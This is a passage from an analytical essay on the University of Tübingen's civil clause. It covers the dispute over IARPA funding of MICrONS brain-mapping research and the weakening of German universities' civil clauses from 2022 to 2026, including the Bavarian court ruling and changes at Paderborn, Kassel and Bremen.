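Sinz called the work "free basic research" and said he had no interest in working for the intelligence services. Marischka replied by citing the slides that IARPA had presented to possible bidders in July 2014, which twice described MICrONS as applied research for the US intelligence services. IARPA also lists MICrONS among its "applied research programs". The agency describes its work in general this way. *Molecular Information Storage (MIST) Proposers' Day* (Markowitz, 2018), a set of slides for a programme on storing data in molecules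 such as DNA, uses the same description. Sinz's description may still be fair to his own work, because a scientist can study how a mouse sees without any interest in espionage, even if the agency pays for the study because it hopes to apply the findings.

The university claimed that the results had no direct military or intelligence use. This is plausible, since a wiring diagram of a mouse's brain is not a surveillance tool. Its spokesman, Karl G. Rijkhoek, went further, saying that an intelligence service could use none of the results. That is hard to believe, because an intelligence agency had designed and paid for the programme. IARPA had assigned the teams scene parsing, which means breaking a complex picture into separate objects and events. According to Marischka, the 2014 slides listed two reasons for this choice. Scene parsing had many applications in intelligence work, and progress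 on it was easier to measure than progress on other hard problems.

IARPA was more open about this interest in some public descriptions than in others. The December 2020 version of its programme page, *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, names scene parsing as a goal but presents the programme as an exchange between neuroscience and data science. On the later page, under the heading "Intelligence Value", IARPA explains that the aim was to close the gap between human analysts and automated pattern recognition.

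The university was in a stronger position on secrecy. "We do nothing that I could not put on the internet," Sinz said, adding that the group had always published its results openly. Marischka accepted that this might well be true, but noted that, according to the 2014 slides, researchers had to submit publications to IARPA first, and the agency could object. Sinz's group wrote on its website that, apart from its commitments under the team's proposal, it was free to choose how it did its research and what, when and where it published.

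Both accounts may be accurate. According to Markowitz, researchers send IARPA a copy before publication, and the programme manager decides whether to require approval or just receive a courtesy copy. If MICrONS followed the same practice, Sinz could have published whatever he liked even though the rules allowed IARPA to intervene. Baylor's contract with Tübingen would settle the question, but neither Marischka nor the university cited it, at least in the university's quoted replies. Marischka also pointed to a notice on the group's papers that lets the US government reprint them for its own purposes. Such notices are routine in research funded by the US government, and anyone, including an intelligence agency, can read a publicly available paper.

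Marischka's broader objection also applied to open research. He argued that funders influence which subjects people study, and that IARPA and DARPA often pay for openly published research and then encourage the scientists to found companies to apply it. On 21 April 2020 the Baylor team's website listed two "related startups" in which Bethge was involved, Layer7AI and Deepart, the latter known for turning photographs into imitations of paintings. Both were gone by 27 April, after the first critical article. Their removal looks like embarrassment, but it is not evidence that either company worked for an intelligence service.

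The *General-Anzeiger* partly agreed with the critics, concluding that IARPA's intentions did not fit the "third way" in AI that Tübingen claimed to offer, between the Chinese surveillance state and American programmes for investigating people.

### Three readings of "peaceful purposes"

Under the civil clause, research at Tübingen "should serve peaceful purposes". This could refer to the researchers' purposes, the funder's purposes or the foreseeable uses of the results, and whether the grant breached the clause depends on which of these counts.

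Sinz's defence relies on the researchers' aim. He wanted to understand vision and build better learning systems, and nobody produced evidence that he wanted anything else. The project easily passes a test based on aims, but almost any research would, including a mathematician's work to improve missile guidance out of pure interest in the equations. The university would also have to accept researchers' own accounts of what they intended.

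The critics' best evidence is IARPA's mission, which Markowitz's slides give as technology for "future overwhelming intelligence advantage". DFG-VK later cited the grant as proof that some Cyber Valley researchers had no scruples about cooperating with intelligence services and armed forces. IARPA serves military intelligence services, but also civilian ones such as the CIA, and its forecasting research covers epidemics as well as military mobilisation. To show a breach of the civil clause, the critics would also have to argue that intelligence work is not peaceful. The next phrase of the clause, that research should enrich the coexistence of peoples, might have helped them, because one country's lead in espionage does little to achieve that.

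Judging research by its funder is odd, though, because the same data would count as peaceful or not depending on which agency had paid. The US health agency NIH helped to pay for this brain map too. Critics who object to the grant because of IARPA's aims also have to explain why those aims became the purpose of the work in Tübingen.

The two sides also disagreed about which foreseeable uses count. The university's case depends on counting only direct uses, a qualification it made in its statement about MICrONS, while IMI's depends on also counting what others may develop from the results. IMI's broader definition is more convincing here than it was for machine vision in general, because an intelligence agency had said what it wanted the research for. But it would also cover much of the other machine learning research at Tübingen. Neither IARPA nor the NIH BRAIN Initiative mentions an intelligence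 service that has used a MICrONS algorithm.

The text allows both readings because the German verb *dienen* (serve) can refer to what somebody intends or to what a thing is good for, and the senate had not added guidelines that might have narrowed its meaning. In practice, the university decided the case through its own vetting.

### The federal government's answer

The Left Party's members of the Bundestag then put 24 questions to the federal government. The education and research ministry replied for the government on 24 June 2020 in *Engagement ausländischer Geheimdienste beim Cyber Valley bei Tübingen*. The members reported the argument that the university was violating its civil clause, but wrote that the clause "recommends" peaceful purposes.

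Some of the federal government's answers were evasive. Asked which federally funded Cyber Valley projects had also received money from IARPA, it replied that it did not fund Cyber Valley. In the same document, it said it had provided about 14.7 million euros for the Tübingen AI Center, which Bethge coordinated. Marischka had found a 2019 conference paper by Sinz, Bethge, Tolias and others that acknowledged support from both the centre and IARPA. Even if the government was right about Cyber Valley's own budget, federal and IARPA money had therefore supported the same research.

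The government also said that it knew of no talks about the grant at leadership level or between intelligence services since March 2018, but warned that its records might be incomplete. The US ambassador in Berlin, Richard Grenell, had been acting head of the US intelligence services since February 2020.

The German government saw an "abstract danger" of leaks, sabotage and influence on the findings whenever a foreign intelligence service is involved in research at a German university. It did not say that any of this had happened in Tübingen. These are dangers to German research, whereas a civil clause is about the harm that research may do to others. Leaks matter little to a group that publishes everything, but the danger of influence is closer to Marischka's complaint about funders, although he worried more about the choice of subjects than about the findings.

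The Left also asked directly whether IARPA's funding contradicted the aims of the clause. The government gave no opinion. It gave a single answer to this and eight other questions, including whether a university's internal vetting was enough and whether civil clauses promote peace at all. It said that universities are responsible for their own research, which they conduct with the academic freedom guaranteed by the Basic Law, under state law and state supervision. The same applied to adopting and complying with civil clauses. It added that federal security law and the conditions attached to federal grants remained in force.

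This accurately describes how Germany divides responsibility for its universities. For the critics, it meant that the university answered to the state of Baden-Württemberg, whose science minister had signed the letter of intent for Cyber Valley.

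## Oversight of Cyber Valley and pressure on civil clauses, 2019 to 2026

The state's science minister also appointed the members of the Public Advisory Board, an independent committee that Cyber Valley set up in 2019 in response to the lecture hall occupation. Its spokesperson was Regina Ammicht Quinn, and her deputy was Ulrich Hemel, who directed the Weltethos-Institut in Tübingen. The institute's *Ethics in Cyber Valley* describes his work on the board.

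### Advice without a veto

According to Cyber Valley's *Public Advisory Board*, the committee's main task is to evaluate research proposals from the universities of Tübingen and Stuttgart and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The committee asks about the research's possible social consequences and unstated assumptions. It also offers to help young researchers with their proposals.

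The board reviews only proposals to the Cyber Valley Research Fund, which holds the companies' contributions. These were less than 5 percent of what all the partners contributed, so the board did not review most of the consortium's research.

The board's advice is not binding. Cyber Valley writes that the board has "neither the mandate nor the authority" to prevent research, and usually no interest in doing so. Responsibility stays with the individual researchers. Ammicht Quinn said in 2026 that the board "did not expressly see itself as a moral control body", presumably meaning that it expressly rejected that role.

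The board would have been an odd choice to enforce the civil clause, even with a veto. It advises a company, Cyber Valley GmbH, whereas the university's own bodies are responsible for enforcing the clause. Two of the three institutions whose proposals the board reads have never been subject to the clause. The board also doesn't have to consider whether a project's purpose is peaceful, although a member could raise the question when discussing social consequences.

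In his May 2020 study, Marischka complained that the "so-called 'ethics council'" had never raised the IARPA funding during the disputes over Cyber Valley and Amazon. He took its silence as a sign that much of Cyber Valley had few scruples about such funders. The board had had time to raise the matter. It held its third meeting on 5 March 2020, according to *Lorena Jaume-Palasi*, Cyber Valley's profile of an AI expert connected with the board, and IMI's first report on the grant appeared in late April. The board never had a proposal to review, because the project had started before the board existed and its money did not come from the fund. But the board's tasks include expressing concerns and taking part in public debate, so it could still have spoken up. Marischka did not show that the board's members knew about the grant, and they may never have looked at money from outside the fund.

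The board now seems to review fewer proposals than before. Ammicht Quinn called reviewing proposals one of its "initial" responsibilities and spoke of it in the past tense, although Cyber Valley still describes it as the board's main task. Cyber Valley's *Public Advisory Board* news archive has no entry between August 2022 and March 2026, when the consortium looked back at the occupation. The board may have worked during that time without announcing it. Cyber Valley also counts a museum exhibition and a citizens' council on AI among its answers to the protests.

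### A commitment and a law

The university kept its civil clause in its 2023 constitution. Export control law, which is binding and carries penalties, also covers some of the research that worried the critics.

The University of Tübingen's *Export Controls in Science and Research* explains the rules to staff. German and European law restricts exports of weapons and of listed dual-use goods, including software and technical knowledge. Unlisted goods can also need approval if the exporter knows they are intended for a critical use. Emailing a colleague abroad, storing software in a cloud that people outside the EU can access, publishing a paper or supervising a doctoral student can all count as exports. Offenders risk up to ten years in prison, and a university can be fined ten million euros, or more in some cases. Tübingen scheduled four two-hour training courses on the subject for 2026.

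These rules do not replace the civil clause, however, because they are meant to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction, uncontrolled arms transfers, terrorism and the use of sensitive goods for repression. If a Tübingen group wrote software that tracks people through a crowd, the rules could stop it from sending the software to a foreign police force that hunts dissidents, though critics would struggle to show that the transfer breached the civil clause. The rules would not normally stop the group from giving the same software to the Bundeswehr, because nothing would leave Germany and the law is not meant to keep technology from the country's own armed forces.

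They would probably not have stopped the IARPA project either. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU regulation exempts basic research and knowledge in the public domain, though it defines them vaguely.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed German research policy. In 2020, the federal research ministry still said it supported only civilian research. In March 2024, it published a position paper calling for closer cooperation between civilian and military research institutions and for funding incentives to encourage it. The same year, the government's expert commission on research and innovation recommended reconsidering the strict separation of civilian and military research and, where appropriate, ending it. The 2025 coalition agreement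 promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research and named artificial intelligence and unmanned systems among the technologies the armed forces need.

Altmann and colleagues, who report these steps, oppose them and cite the national rectors' conference, which criticised the possibility that money for civilian research could go to dual-use and military work instead. The ministry's change of course matters in Tübingen because the ministry had helped to pay for the Tübingen AI Center. With enough grant money, the ministry could draw researchers into defence work without any change to a civil clause.

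In July 2024, Bavaria's parliament passed a law to support the Bundeswehr. BV Opfer der NS-Militärjustiz (2024), an association for the victims of Nazi military justice, quotes the law in a critical commentary. The law prohibited any restriction of research to civilian uses, with the word "Zivilklausel" in brackets, and allowed Germany and its NATO allies to use research results for military purposes. It also required universities to work with the Bundeswehr if the state ministry found, at the Bundeswehr's request, that national security made this necessary.

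The education union GEW and other plaintiffs challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court. On 3 March 2026, the court ruled that Bavaria may forbid civil clauses but may not force universities to cooperate, according to Stemmler's *Zum Abschuss freigegeben* (2026). Junge Welt's *Teilerfolg* (2026) reports that the court found the duty to cooperate violated the rule of law and the freedom of research. *Civil Clause (Zivilklausel)*, a guide from Paderborn University's student executive committee (AStA), says the court upheld the ban on civil clauses because the ban protects individual scientists whose university might otherwise stop them from doing defence research.

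Freedom of research therefore worked against both sides. The ruling also shows a weakness in the argument that a university may adopt a civil clause as part of its self-government. The plaintiffs used a procedure open to any citizen, and the headnotes to Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026) state that citizens cannot base such an action on the universities' right to govern themselves. A university suing in its own name might have more success relying on that right.

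The ruling applies only in Bavaria. If neighbouring Baden-Württemberg considered a similar law, Tübingen's rector, Karla Pollmann, would be prominent in the debate. She has chaired the conference of the state's nine university heads since April 2026, according to Landesrektoratekonferenz Baden-Württemberg's *Vorstandswechsel in der Landesrektoratekonferenz* (2026). But Bavaria's wording probably would not apply to Tübingen's clause, which does not restrict research to civilian uses.

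### Paderborn, Kassel and Bremen

Elsewhere, universities have weakened their clauses themselves. Paderborn's basic constitution committed research, teaching, study and knowledge transfer "exclusively" to civilian and peaceful purposes. In 2026 the university's leadership proposed reducing this to a statement that the university contributes to a peaceful and democratic society. On 8 July the senate voted for a change whose wording it had received only shortly before.

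Paderborn University's student parliament called the result a de facto abolition in its *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel* (2026). It complained that the leadership had justified the change mainly by claiming that civil clauses were unconstitutional, and had relied on the university's own employment lawyer without consulting a constitutional expert. If that is accurate, the senate decided a disputed question of constitutional law on weak legal advice. The Bavarian ruling would not have settled the question, because a court can uphold a state's ban on civil clauses without finding that all such clauses are unlawful in states without a ban.

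The University of Kassel then changed its civil clause on 4 November, according to dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026). Much like Darmstadt's, the old clause committed the university exclusively to peaceful aims and said its work should fulfil civilian purposes. The new version keeps the peaceful aims but no longer restricts research to civilian purposes, according to seemoz's *Streik an Unis* (2026). In an October ballot, 82 percent of the students who voted wanted to keep the old clause. Turnout was high for a student ballot at 18 percent, but only about one student in seven voted to keep the clause. A staff petition collected 876 signatures.

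After the senate's decision, about a hundred students occupied Kassel's largest lecture hall. The university called the police, who cleared the hall before dawn, whereas the 2018 occupation in Tübingen had lasted for weeks.

Bremen, where the German clauses began, may be the next to abolish its clause, which has been part of state law since 2015, on a motion by the Green politician Henrike Müller. On 3 December 2026 the conservative CDU and the liberal FDP announced that they wanted to abolish it and would go to court. *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* (Böhm, 2026) reported that Müller, now the state's science minister, also wants to abolish it.

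The new text in Kassel resembles the one Tübingen adopted in 2010. Students in Paderborn and protesters in Kassel say such changes abolish the civil clause, and by their standard Tübingen never had one. People who want more defence research at German universities therefore have little to gain by attacking Tübingen's clause.

### What the arguments mean for a loose clause

In its guide, AStA Uni Paderborn fairly summarises the case for abolishing civil clauses. Critics argue that national defence helps to keep the peace and that the clauses stop scientists from choosing their subjects. They add that nobody can guarantee that a navigation system or a robotic arm will never have a military use, so a strict clause puts whole fields under suspicion. AStA also warns that a university with a clause could miss out on government money for dual-use projects. seemoz points out that universities are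 short of money, which makes this more pressing.

Little of this is an argument against Tübingen's wording. If defence keeps the peace, defence research can serve a peaceful purpose, and the university can allow it without deleting anything. The clause also did not keep out money from the defence ministry or IARPA. It may still have deprived the university of partnerships if researchers avoided defence projects for fear of protests, but deleting it would not necessarily stop the protests. Stephan Theobald, a professor and senator at Kassel, defends the change there on grounds of academic freedom and university autonomy, themes of the podcast episode Universität Kassel's *Zivilklausel*. But a "should" in a preamble barely restricts academic freedom, and an autonomous university is free to keep a clause or drop it.

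The blurred line between civilian and military technology is a more serious problem. Stefan Stache, who represents the trade union list in Kassel's senate, responded to it in Zivile Uni Kassel's press release *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), written by staff who wanted to keep Kassel's clause. He said it was nothing new that armies could use civilian goods, and that research could still be classed as civilian or military by its purpose. This argument suits Tübingen's clause, which is about purposes, but it works best when everyone involved in a project has the same purpose. In the IARPA project, the scientists and their funder had different purposes.

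Some arguments for keeping civil clauses also need a stricter text than Tübingen's. In the paper by Altmann and colleagues, Alexander Glazov, a physicist at the research centre DESY in Hamburg, argues that military research contradicts open access to results. He expects it to close laboratories to foreign colleagues and make them targets for cyberattacks. His objection is strong where research is secret, but Tübingen's clause does not require publication. A rule that all results must be publishable would address secrecy more directly, but it would probably have allowed the IARPA project.

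International cooperation is another reason to keep military work out. John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, recalls in the same paper that talks about a partnership with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, collapsed after the prospective partners revealed that they worked on military lasers. CERN's convention bars it from work for military requirements, but it collaborates with some institutes that also do military research, provided that a fence separates the two groups. A partner like CERN would want to know what research Tübingen does, and the clause gives little indication.

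The argument about funders' influence applies better. Thea Riebe and Jürgen Altmann report a warning from FONAS, an association of disarmament researchers, that money and career incentives increasingly favour militarily relevant fields. FONAS argues that without civil clauses, individual scientists would have to bear the responsibility for refusing such work. Scientists who want to refuse can cite Tübingen's clause, and critics can hold the university to it. Scientists must still make the decision themselves, as they must under Cyber Valley's rules.

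Kassel's staff went further in Zivile Universität Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel* (2026), proposing an elected ethics commission, independent of the university's leadership and senate, whose decisions would bind the university. Such a commission could have ruled on the IARPA grant, which Cyber Valley's advisory board had no power to do. It would also have had to justify, under Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, any decision to stop a professor's research.
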